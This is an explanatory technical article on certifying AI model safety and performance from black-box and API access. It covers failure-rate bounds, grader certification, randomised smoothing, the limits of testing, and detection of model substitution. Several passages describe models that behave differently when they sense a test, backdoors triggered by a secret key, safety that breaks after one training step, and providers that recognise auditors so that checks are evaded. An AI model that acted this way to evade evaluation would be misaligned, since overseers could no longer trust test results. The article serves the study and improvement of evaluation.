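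Testing several versions of a model or reusing test prompts can invalidate the bound. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, on 3,000 fresh prompts each. The chance that at least one version passes every test is about 64 per cent. The usual remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates, which here raises the requirement from 3,000 clean tests to about 6,000 per version. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) combines this correction with the exact bound when choosing between prompts, and issues no certificate if no candidate qualifies. The correction does not help if developers repair the failures they find and rerun the same prompts, or if the model saw the test questions in training. In those cases the certifier needs new prompts.

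The draws must also be independent. If 3,000 prompts consist of 300 questions in ten wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of a question alike, the certifier has only 300 independent tests. If the model passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is then 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues count each conversation as one test because the replies within it depend on one another.

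Finally, the bound applies to the rate of failures the grader flags, which may differ from the model's actual failure rate. If the grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 clean results support a failure rate below 0.2 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. LLMCert-B's detector for the gender prompts agreed with human judgement in 76 per cent of cases. That figure alone is not enough to correct the bounds, because it does not separate missed bias, which makes a model look better, from false alarms, which make it look worse. The method also counted refusals as unbiased, so some high scores came from models that had declined to answer.

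### Certifying the grader

If a model does the grading, one can also certify the grader. The simplest way is to compare its grades with human labels on fresh examples and calculate an exact bound on its error rate. But labelled safety data can be scarce, and developers may want to use all of it for training. Lamb and colleagues instead use a PAC-Bayes bound, which lets developers use the same examples for both training and certification.

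A judge that has trained on the examples may have memorised them, so its error rate on them is probably too low. The bound compensates with a penalty for complexity. Before looking at the data, the certifier fixes a base model and a code for describing changes to it. A change that takes few bits to describe cannot store much about individual examples, so it earns a small penalty. If the trained judge makes no errors on *n* examples, the bound on its true error rate is

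1 − exp(−[*B* ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2*n*))/β)]/*n*),

where *B* is the length of the description in bits, including a little overhead, and β is the acceptable risk of error. The general formula adds a term for the errors on the examples. Without the complexity penalty and the small correction 2 + √(2*n*), this would be the exact bound for zero failures.

The method gives a useful bound only when the change to the model is very small. Lamb and colleagues compressed the whole change to Llama Guard 3, a safety judge with eight billion parameters, into 80 bits. With 792 examples, no errors and β = 5 per cent, the formula gives a bound of about 8 per cent. The same number of fresh examples without an error would give 0.4 per cent, so fresh labels are much better evidence where they are available. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added weights, took between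 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest data set, and gave no useful bound even with about 300,000 examples.

The researchers tested five judges on four data sets. On the largest, their compressed method certified error rates of at most 17 to 23 per cent, depending on the judge. Its error rate on test data was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. The guarantee also assumes that the base model was not trained on the certification examples. The researchers say they know of no such overlap, but the data sets are public benchmarks and the base models came from other companies.

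Error rates of this size limit what can be certified using a judge. In the worst case, every error is a failure that the judge missed, so the true failure rate can be as high as the bound on reported failures plus the bound on the judge's error rate. If a judge's error rate is certified to be at most 17 per cent and it reports no failures in 3,000 replies, the combined result certifies only that the model's failure rate is below about 17 per cent. The judge's true error rate may be much lower, but showing that takes more human labels.

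### A worst-case certificate from random noise

Even if a model has a low failure rate, a small change to a particular input could change its answer. A certifier needs only one query to check whether the model classifies a labelled input correctly. Checking that no nearby input gets a different answer may take many more, and for some simple kinds of classifier there is no limit to how many (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020, *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*).

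Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in an influential 2019 paper, gets round this by changing the classifier. Given a classifier *f*, it defines a new classifier *g*. To classify an input *x*, *g* adds random noise to many copies of *x*, runs *f* on each and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Suppose there are two classes and *f* answers "tumour" on a share *p* of noisy copies, where *p* is more than one half. Then *g* gives the same answer for every input within a distance

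*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

of *x*, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The argument goes as follows:

1. Moving the input by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*.
2. Of all classifiers that answer "tumour" on a share *p* of the original cloud, the one whose share falls most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.
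3. For that classifier, the share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ).
4. This stays above one half as long as *d* is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*), so "tumour" remains the most common answer.

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. In practice, the certifier has to estimate *p* from queries and put a lower confidence bound into the formula. If *f* outputs "tumour" on 900 of 1,000 noisy copies, the exact 95 per cent lower bound on *p* is about 0.88, which reduces the radius to about 0.6. If it outputs "tumour" on all of 3,000 copies, the bound is about 0.999 and the radius is about 1.55.

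The certificate applies to *g*, not to the original classifier *f*, which may still change its answer after a tiny change to the scan because a few bad points near *x* hardly affect the average. To benefit from the guarantee, the hospital would have to use *g*, running the software many times for every scan and accepting any loss of accuracy from the noise. It could do this without the vendor's help. Averaging over noise limits how fast the output can change, which provides the further assumption that a black-box guarantee needs.

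The guarantee covers every change within the radius, but the radius can be small in practice. On a scan with a million pixels and brightness values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows every pixel to change by only 0.00064 if all change equally, which is about a sixth of one step on a 256-level grey scale. A modest rotation usually changes the image by much more than the radius allows. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius, and that answer may be wrong.

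Text needs a different kind of noise and a different measure of distance. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to the detection of harmful requests, and certifies it against attackers who replace a limited number of tokens or add a suffix. The tests used a million random samples for each prompt, and the full set, on 50 prompts, took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Each certificate has 99 per cent confidence for its own prompt, with no joint guarantee for all 50. An attacker who rewrites the whole request may also change more tokens than the certificate allows. One reason to use random defences despite the computation they require is that the paper's strongest white-box attacks reduced the worst-case robustness of most non-random defences to nearly zero.

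## Is the ability to run the model at will enough?

Sampling and smoothing need only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Shen argues that this ability, his level 2, is enough to judge a model on any contract. He reasons that a contract concerns only what the model does, not how it does it, so anyone who can run the model on any data and any task can gather evidence about any contract without understanding the model's internals.

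People already judge many machines this way. Shen says that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that heart patients check their pulse by hand after getting a pacemaker but gradually learn to trust the device. He claims only that testing lets people find out whether a model is trustworthy.

How much the argument proves depends on what "enough" means. If it means only that the certifier can arrive at some trustworthiness score, the claim is true but weak, because Shen grants that any kind of certificate supports a score, including one from documents alone. The stronger claim is that the certifier can arrive at an accurate score. Shen comes close to making this true by definition, since he defines level 2 access as the access people generally need to say accurately how a model performs on any task and data set. But he also describes it as the ability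 to run the model at will without seeing inside. Whether that ability always yields accurate answers is a question for mathematics and experiment, and it depends on four premises:

- The certifier can get data from the contract's distribution, or something close to it.
- The certifier can send as many queries as the contract requires.
- The certifier can compute every task from the model's outputs on the inputs tested.
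- The certifier controls the random seed and the rest of the input.

Shen concedes that level 2 access is sufficient "in principle" and that judging a model in practice may take "enormous effort". Black-box testing cannot certify a model until someone has clearly defined the contract and collected enough data. People who understand a model's internals can sometimes predict its failures from little or no data.

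### Randomness and agents

The premise about seeds often fails for commercial language models. Users can usually set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should get the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that providers' APIs still give varying answers at this setting. The causes include rounding in the arithmetic, parallel processing and the way a server groups requests into batches, none of which an outside tester controls.

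Agents are even harder to treat as fixed functions. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reads the results before deciding on its next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs, in which twelve agent set-ups each attempted 500 tasks ten times. Each task was to fix a reported problem in a software project. The score of the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. Even at temperature 0, one set-up using Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and small differences then grew because the agent reads its own earlier steps and the tools' responses.

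Scores on single tasks vary much more between runs than averages over 500 tasks do. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on another. One of the set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had, averaged over the tasks, a 53 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts but only a 16 per cent chance of succeeding all five times.

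A model that uses tools is still a fixed function if everything the tools return counts as part of its input. But the tester then doesn't control the whole input, since a website, for example, may change between runs. A failure may therefore not recur, and one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Average-case certificates are still possible if the certifier includes the tools' behaviour in the contract's distribution and repeats the runs. A contract can also require consistency directly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measures of whether repeated attempts reach the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts.

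### Certifying within a query budget

Suppose a contract requires that small changes to an input never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Ashtiani and colleagues asked when a certifier can check this with a limited number of queries. For each input *x*, they fix a neighbourhood, the set of changed versions that the contract allows for. The robust loss of a classifier is the probability that it gets a random input wrong or gives a different answer somewhere in that input's neighbourhood. A class of classifiers is certifiable if some procedure achieves

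|estimate − robust loss| < ε, with probability at least 1 − δ,

for every classifier in the class and every distribution of inputs. The number of samples and queries may depend on ε and δ but on nothing else.

The main example is a very simple kind of classifier called a half-plane. For instance, a program might treat two measurements of a tumour as a point in the plane, then answer "malignant" if the point lies on one side of a straight line and "benign" if it lies on the other.

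If a patient's two measurements may change by at most 1 in total, the possible values form a diamond centred on the original measurements. Five queries per patient are then enough, one at the centre and one at each corner. A straight decision boundary that cuts into the diamond must separate at least one corner from the centre, so if all four corners get the same answer as the centre, every other point in the diamond does too. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 patients, and therefore 3,690 queries, are enough to estimate the robust loss to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

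If the contract instead allows any move of length at most 1, the neighbourhood is a disc, and no finite number of queries is enough. However many points the certifier tests, a line can still cut a sliver off the disc between them. To prove this, Ashtiani and colleagues suppose that all patients have the same measurements and that the program classifies them correctly. The robust loss is then 1 if the line cuts the disc and 0 if it misses. They show that an opponent who answers the queries without first choosing a line can always leave two lines possible, one that just cuts the disc and one that just misses it. Whatever the certifier concludes, the opponent can then choose the line that makes the conclusion wrong. The proof covers only certifiers who follow a fixed rule, and the researchers left those who choose queries at random to future work.

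Allowing the certifier a small tolerance γ solves the problem. The certifier must raise the alarm if some move of length 1 changes the answer, must not raise it if all moves of length 1 + γ are harmless, and may do either in between. It can then query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1 + γ. If every corner agrees with the centre, all moves of length 1 are harmless. If a corner disagrees, the certifier has found a harmful move no longer than 1 + γ. The number of corners grows roughly in proportion to 1/√γ, with 23 needed for a tolerance of 1 per cent and 223 for 0.01 per cent.

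Tolerance does not help with every simple class. One example is the class of classifiers that answer 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, which is about as simple as a class can be by the standard measure of complexity in learning theory. After any number of queries that all return 0, that point may still lie inside the smaller circle or outside the larger one. A backdoor that responds to one exact input has the same form.

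### Witness sets

In the cases that a certifier can handle, each input has a witness set, which is a list of points where the model's answers show, for every classifier in the class, whether the input has a neighbour with a different answer. If the classifiers are half-planes and the neighbourhood is a diamond, the witness set consists of the centre and the four corners. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that a finite witness set exists if classifiers in the class can pick out only finitely many smallest pieces of the neighbourhood. A half-plane can touch a diamond at only one corner, which gives four such pieces, but it can touch a disc at any point on the edge, which gives infinitely many.

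The limit also applies to attackers. If an attacker could use a list of queries fixed in advance to find a failing neighbour for every input that has one, that list would be a witness set. So where no finite witness set exists, no attacker with a finite, fixed list can succeed on every such input. This offers limited reassurance, because a real attacker can adapt their queries and needs only one failure.

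A witness set works only for the class it was made for, so the certifier has to know in advance that the program is a half-plane. Queries cannot establish this, because a half-plane with one exceptional point somewhere inside the diamond would give the same five answers. Even this easy certificate therefore needs information about the design as well as queries, and a large neural network does not belong to any class nearly as simple.

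With the program's coefficients, the disc is no harder than the diamond. Suppose the program answers "malignant" when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* > 0.

The distance from a patient to the line is then

|*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*| / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²).

If the coefficients are *w*₁ = 3, *w*₂ = 4 and *b* = −10, a patient at (1, 1) is 3/5 = 0.6 from the line, so a move of length 1 can change the answer. A patient at (0, 0) is 2 from the line, so a move of length 1 cannot change the answer. One calculation per patient shows whether the answer can change, which no finite number of queries could establish, although the same calculation is far harder for a neural network.

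### Failures that are rare in testing

Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* uses a self-driving car to illustrate the theorem about situations that are rare in testing and common in use. The car's tests included almost no snow, but its buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

Let *m* be the number of test drives and ε the share of test drives with snow. Let δ now stand for the share of the buyer's drives with snow, and *L* for the difference between the car's failure rates in snow and elsewhere. Compare two cars that behave identically except that one of them handles snow badly. The proof then goes as follows:

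1. The chance that none of the *m* test drives has snow is (1 − ε)^*m*. In that case both cars produce the same results.
2. If either car is equally likely to be the one on test, the tester can then only guess which it is, and half of all guesses are wrong. The overall chance of a wrong guess is therefore at least ½(1 − ε)^*m*.
3. For this buyer, the two cars' true failure rates differ by δ*L*. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δ*L*/2.
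4. Multiplying these gives an average error of at least

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*,

and for at least one of the two cars the expected error must be this large, however cleverly the tester analyses the results.

For example, a tester might make 1,000 drives, each with a one in 10,000 chance of snow (ε = 0.0001), while it snows on half of the buyer's drives (δ = 0.5). One car never fails and the other fails whenever it snows (*L* = 1), so their true failure rates for the buyer are 0 and 50 per cent. The bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11, so the tester's estimate of the failure rate will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the cars.

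A slightly different argument doubles this figure. If no snow falls during the test drives, the tester reports the same estimate for both cars. The distances from that estimate to 0 and 50 per cent must add up to at least 50 points, so the average error is at least 25 points. Multiplying by 0.905, the chance of no snow, gives about 23. Srivastava's lower bound falls to about 5 points after 10,000 test drives and below 0.1 after 50,000.

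A much easier solution is to test the car in snow. The bound assumes a tester who draws from a fixed set of conditions and has no data from the buyer's region. A hundred of the buyer's own drives would almost certainly expose the problem without anyone inspecting the car's software. The tester lacks contract data, and even Srivastava's result for evaluators who can inspect the model assumes samples from actual use.

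A tester who doesn't know that snow is the problem can still search for failures, choosing each test in the light of earlier results. To find the limits of this approach, Srivastava scatters a model's failures across the inputs by a random rule, so that every new query has the same chance ε of hitting one, whatever the tester's strategy. For the worst model of this kind, the expected error is at least

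(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

With the same numbers, the floor is only about 0.00002, because failures scattered in this way are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, someone with a secret key can make a model misbehave on every input it meets in use, even though no efficient tester without the key can tell it from a safe one.

These results concern models built to be as hard to test as possible, and Srivastava notes that they do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. But a similar problem can arise in less contrived ways. If a model reacts to signs that it is being tested, passing the test does not establish how it behaves elsewhere, as Santos-Grueiro argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026).

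When the tests do cover the failure, a tester can find it by running enough of them. A failure that occurs on one test input in 1,000 takes an average of 1,000 random queries to find. The 3,000 tests in the earlier example have a 95 per cent chance of triggering it at least once, and about 4,600 tests have a 99 per cent chance. The tester must also recognise the failure when it appears.

### Contracts over unbounded inputs

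Some contracts cover every input that anyone could ever send. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no method can reliably certify alignment over such a domain. The argument concerns three properties that one might want from a verification procedure:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned model.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned one.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.

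Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these but not all three, and gives two separate reasons.

One reason is that the computation is hard. For common feedforward networks, checking whether a property holds on every input is NP-hard, so no procedure can do it quickly in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A particular network may still be easy to check. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem of 1953 rules out a general procedure, however long it runs. Agarwal grants that the theorem does not strictly apply to language models in use, because they have limited context windows and finite numerical precision.

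The other reason is lack of evidence, since a tractable procedure can examine only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two models that agree on all of them but differ in alignment. A sound procedure must then reject both, including the aligned one. The assumption is plausible for large networks and contracts that cover every input, because a network can behave well on every tested input and badly on another. But for a certifier who relies on queries, making this assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion.

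The result also doesn't apply to a certifier who can read the weights. Agarwal defines a verification procedure as something that receives the model itself, but infers in the proof that two models that give the same answers must get the same verdict. That follows only if the procedure ignores their weights.

In Agarwal's example, a model takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than a threshold θ. The model counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot distinguish a model with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06. A single query at 0.05 can, and it settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly, which can be settled by reading θ. Agarwal's general bound for this example avoids this problem by moving the boundary between aligned and misaligned models to a point the procedure has not queried, but a real certifier would know the boundary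 before choosing the queries.

The alignment score in this example is the share of inputs on which the model outputs 1, which random sampling can estimate to any desired precision. Agarwal accepts such certificates, which carry a small stated risk of error, as one of three options. The others are to restrict the contract to a bounded set of inputs and to accept very long running times. So the argument rules out quick and infallible certificates for every model over an unlimited domain, but not weaker ones.

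### Which contracts the claim covers

Shen's claim holds for contracts about how often a fixed model succeeds, if the certifier has samples from the contract's distribution and a reliable way to mark the outputs. The tolerable failure rate must also be high enough to check with the number of tests available. Many practical contracts meet these conditions. A hospital with plenty of its own labelled scans, for instance, can check whether its X-ray software meets the contract without seeing the weights.

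Shen's claim does not hold for most contracts that demand something of every input in a large set. A digital model has finitely many possible inputs, so unlimited queries could settle these contracts in principle, but testing every input is practical only when there are few enough of them. A form with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible inputs, while the number of possible greyscale scans with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness is more than two million digits long. For inputs like these scans, a worst-case certificate requires knowledge of the model's structure or a modification such as smoothing.

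Even unlimited queries cannot show whether a model will meet a contract about its behaviour after further training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) that no black-box evaluation can certify that a model will still avoid forbidden outputs after its weights change. Two networks can give the same output on every input and still have different weights, so the same training step can affect them differently. The researchers also built language models that passed standard safety tests but misbehaved after a single training step on harmless data. Shen's argument assumes the model is a fixed function, so it does not carry over to a retrained model. A hospital that fine-tunes its X-ray software on its own scans therefore has to test the new version before relying on it.

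## How does access through an API change what can be certified?

Shen's argument assumes a fixed model that the tester can run at will. Most customers of a commercial language model reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers. They send inputs and read outputs, as in ideal black-box access, but the provider decides how many inputs they may send, what happens to each one before it reaches a model, and which model processes it.

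### Certifying a served system

Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. At 100 prompts a day, the 3,000 failure-free tests needed to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent would take a month. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the result combines tests of two systems, only the second of which customers will use. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, point out that providers can fine-tune a model or update the software that runs it without telling users.

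Providers also add filters and system prompts that testers cannot see, and they usually do not document their decoding settings. Testers do not fully control the randomness, and even a setting they appear to control may have no effect. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) probed 36 services that offered one of two openly available models, and six showed no sign of applying the requested temperature.

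A certificate obtained through an API therefore applies to the served system (the model plus its filters, hidden prompts and settings) during the test period. It should include the test dates and the settings requested. Testing the served system is usually right for customers, because that is what they will use. It is less suitable for a regulator who wants to know what the model itself can do, since filters can hide abilities that would reappear in another product built on the same weights.

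### One model, two scores

How a tester connects to a model can affect the result as much as the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 in its *Results*, using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

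ARC Prize's report on an earlier model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, explains the two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up uses two features of the provider's interface, one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and one that condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. With reasoning effort set to "high", GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with the adapted one.

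OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent with it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reported much better results with the two features switched on. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings makes comparisons between models fair.

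Both scores are sound evidence, but for different contracts. A developer building a product with OpenAI's features should go by the higher score, while someone comparing models through the same plain interface needs the lower one. For a contract that limits what a model can do, such as a test for dangerous abilities, the lower score would be badly misleading. Outside testers also can't recreate the adapted set-up without the provider's help, because they can't see the reasoning that the set-up preserves.

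### Checking that the model is still the same

A customer who relies on last month's certificate needs a reason to think the same model is still answering. Asking the model is little help, because models often can't identify their own version, and a system prompt can instruct them to give another name. Comparing individual answers with those of a trusted copy doesn't work either. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several services that offered two open models, using settings that should always select the most likely token. No answer exactly matched the one from the researchers' own copy.

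Gao and colleagues compare distributions of answers instead. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose 25 prompts. In the main experiments these were fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect 250 answers from a trusted reference and 250 from the API, or about ten per prompt from each, at temperature 1 and with at most 50 tokens per answer.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
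4. Average these counts over pairs within the reference sample (*A*), pairs within the API sample (*B*) and pairs with one answer from each (*C*), and calculate *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
5. Do the same 1,000 times with both samples drawn from the reference. Raise the alarm if the API's result is higher than 95 per cent of these.

If the two sources are the same, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. Suppose that, on average, reference answers agree with each other at 12 positions, API answers agree with each other at 14, and answers from different sources agree at only 11. The result is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. Step 5 shows whether chance could easily produce a 4.

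The test's false alarm rate is set at 5 per cent. Its power is the chance of an alarm when something has changed, and the median was 77.4 per cent in trials on five altered models. The alterations were either a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the text, or quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest quantisation, from 32 bits per weight to 16. In a harder version that compares characters instead of tokens, it always detected when one model was swapped for another, except within the Llama family, where power was about 75 per cent.

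In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and flagged 11, using a stricter false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A flag does not show that a service is worse, since the size of the difference in outputs was only moderately correlated with the difference in accuracy on programming tasks.

An API's answers can be compared with those from a copy of the model's weights or with the API's own earlier answers. A certifier can therefore save a few hundred answers with the certificate, and anyone can compare new answers with them later, even if the weights are secret. This checks only whether the service has stayed the same since certification, not whether the provider was serving the advertised model to begin with.

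Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. With a power of 77 per cent, the test misses nearly a quarter of changes. It cannot detect some differences however many answers the tester collects, because its result depends only on how often each token appears at each position. For example, it could not distinguish a model that answers a prompt with "yes yes" or "no no" equally often from one that answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often.

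### Partial substitution

A provider can also send only some of the requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their quantised versions. When 20 per cent of the answers came from the quantised version, Gao and colleagues' test flagged a substitution about as often as it would have by chance.

Mei and colleagues designed a newer test for this problem that requires the weights of the advertised model. The tester uses the weights to measure how surprising each API answer is compared with what that model would typically write. An honest provider's choice of temperature makes all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the test first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The test flags the API if the count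 out of 200 answers exceeds a threshold, which is between five and eight depending on the model and type of request.

In 13 of 16 cases where a different model had written 10 per cent of the answers, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time using 200 requests. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 honest services. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer. With long answers and default settings, the test detected it at most 7 per cent of the time, even when it had written a quarter of the answers.

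Small shares can matter to a certificate. Suppose a certified model fails on 0.1 per cent of prompts and a substitute fails on 10 per cent. If the substitute handles one request in 20, the overall failure rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%,

or six times the certified rate. At this share of substitution, the power of the newer test ranged from 0 to 96 per cent with 200 requests.

Honest changes can also invalidate a certificate, because a bound on a failure rate depends on the decoding settings staying the same. Mei and colleagues designed their test to ignore changes in temperature and similar settings, which suits a customer checking that they are getting the model they paid for. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a method with the same aim. With 80 queries, it flagged a different underlying model 78 per cent of the time and a small change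 in temperature only 8 per cent of the time. A certifier should instead prefer a test that is sensitive to such changes, like that of Gao and colleagues with a single reference, and accept that some of its alarms will have innocent causes.

### When the provider can recognise the auditor

All these tests examine only the answers the auditor receives. If the provider can tell which queries come from an auditor, it can answer those with the advertised model and all other queries with a cheaper one. The auditor then compares the genuine model with itself, and extra queries do not help detect the substitution. Partial recognition also weakens the test. If a provider substitutes half of its ordinary answers but recognises 90 per cent of the auditor's queries, only 5 per cent of the auditor's answers come from the substitute.

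Failure rates measured through an API can also be misleading, because a provider that recognises test prompts may treat them differently from its customers' prompts. Well-known benchmark questions are particularly easy to recognise, and sending the same prompt ten times is also unusual. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic and requests only one answer to each. This makes the test harder to recognise, but ruling out recognition would take something like cryptographic proof of which model ran.

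### What token probabilities add

Some APIs return token probabilities along with the text, and these can replace much of the sampling. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the correct answer of a multiple-choice question, the tester can read that number directly, whereas an estimate from 100 sampled answers would typically be off by four or five percentage points.

The saving is much larger for rare outputs. The probability of a particular text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005, the probability of the sequence is

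0.01 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Someone who can submit the prompt with the three tokens attached and see a probability for each gets this figure from a single pass through the model. By sampling, they would need a million attempts on average to see the sequence once. An API that returns probabilities only for the likeliest tokens at each position may leave out the ones that matter.

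People usually want to know about a whole class of outputs, such as all harmful replies to a prompt. The possible replies form a tree that branches at every token. A tester can explore part of the tree, judge the replies found there and add up their probabilities. If the harmful replies found so far have a total probability of 0.002 and the safe ones a total of 0.97, the unexplored remainder has a probability of 0.028. At one extreme all of it is safe, and at the other all of it is harmful, so

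0.002 ≤ risk ≤ 0.002 + 0.028 = 0.03.

Unlike a bound from sampling, this one can't be wrong because of an unlucky draw. It depends on the judgements being correct. Only finished replies can count as safe, because a reply that starts out harmless can still become harmful.

The upper bound is rarely practical for long replies. Even if the most likely token at every position has a probability of 0.9, the most likely 128-token reply has a probability of only 0.9¹²⁸, or about one in 700,000, so covering 97 per cent of the total probability would mean judging an enormous number of replies. The upper bound is feasible for one-word answers and other very predictable outputs. The lower bound is easier, since a few harmful replies are enough to make it greater than zero.

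### Lower bounds on rare harms

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to calculate lower bounds on the probability of a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. The program starts from an empty reply and repeatedly extends the most promising unfinished reply with each of its 10 or 20 most likely next tokens. When a rule marks a partial reply as harmful, the program adds that reply's probability to the total and stops extending it. The method assumes that a harmful partial reply stays harmful however it continues, so its probability includes all its possible continuations.

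The program uses the model's activations to identify promising partial replies. It favours those that are fairly likely and whose activations point in a "harmful" direction, calculated beforehand as the difference between the average activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies.

The experiments used small open models. For each of four prompts, the table gives the highest lower bound and, for comparison, the exact 95 per cent interval from ordinary sampling with the same settings and budget (about 1,000 tokens).

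| What the prompt asks for | Model | Lower bound from the tree | Interval from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a peaceful purpose | Phi-4 | 3 in 100 trillion | 0 to 28% |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 6 in 10 million | 0 to 4.9% |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 in 100 million | 0 to 9.2% |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.3 in a million | 0 to 10% |

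Sampling found no harmful replies in any of these cases, so it could not show that the risk was above zero. The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about a dozen replies from Phi-4. A larger sample would give much lower upper bounds, but it would still be very unlikely to include an event with a probability of 3 in 100 trillion.

The tree gives no upper bound here, so the true risk could be far above the lower bound. For the bomb prompt, the two methods together put the risk between 6 in 10 million and 4.9 per cent, a range of about 80,000-fold. In the first three experiments, "harmful" meant only that the reply contained one of three listed terms, so a reply that mentions a chemical in passing would be counted and a dangerous reply that avoids the listed words would be missed.

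The lower bound is valid because the token probabilities are exact and the program counts no reply twice. The activations only guide the search. If they misdirect it, the program finds fewer harmful replies and the bound is lower, possibly zero, but still correct. A tester with token probabilities but no activations could therefore also calculate valid bounds, for example by exploring the most likely replies first, though probably with a larger budget. A list of the 20 most likely tokens would be enough, because any token missing from the list remains unexplored.

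Such bounds would be less reliable through a commercial API. They require the probabilities that the service actually uses to pick tokens at the temperature customers get, and the tester has to trust the provider to report these correctly. A filter may also remove a harmful reply after the model has written it. Cai and colleagues found, too, that the same model gives slightly different probabilities on different hardware and software.

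### What providers offer

In March 2025, Cai and colleagues compared how many token probabilities eleven providers returned at each position. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20. Google's Vertex AI, Hugging Face and Anyscale returned up to five, and Together.ai and Cohere returned only one. Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon Bedrock and Nebius returned none. Providers may have changed their policies since, so a certifier needs to check the documentation for each model. In October 2026, Mei and colleagues still described lists of the top 20 as common among APIs. Activations are normally available only to evaluators with special access.

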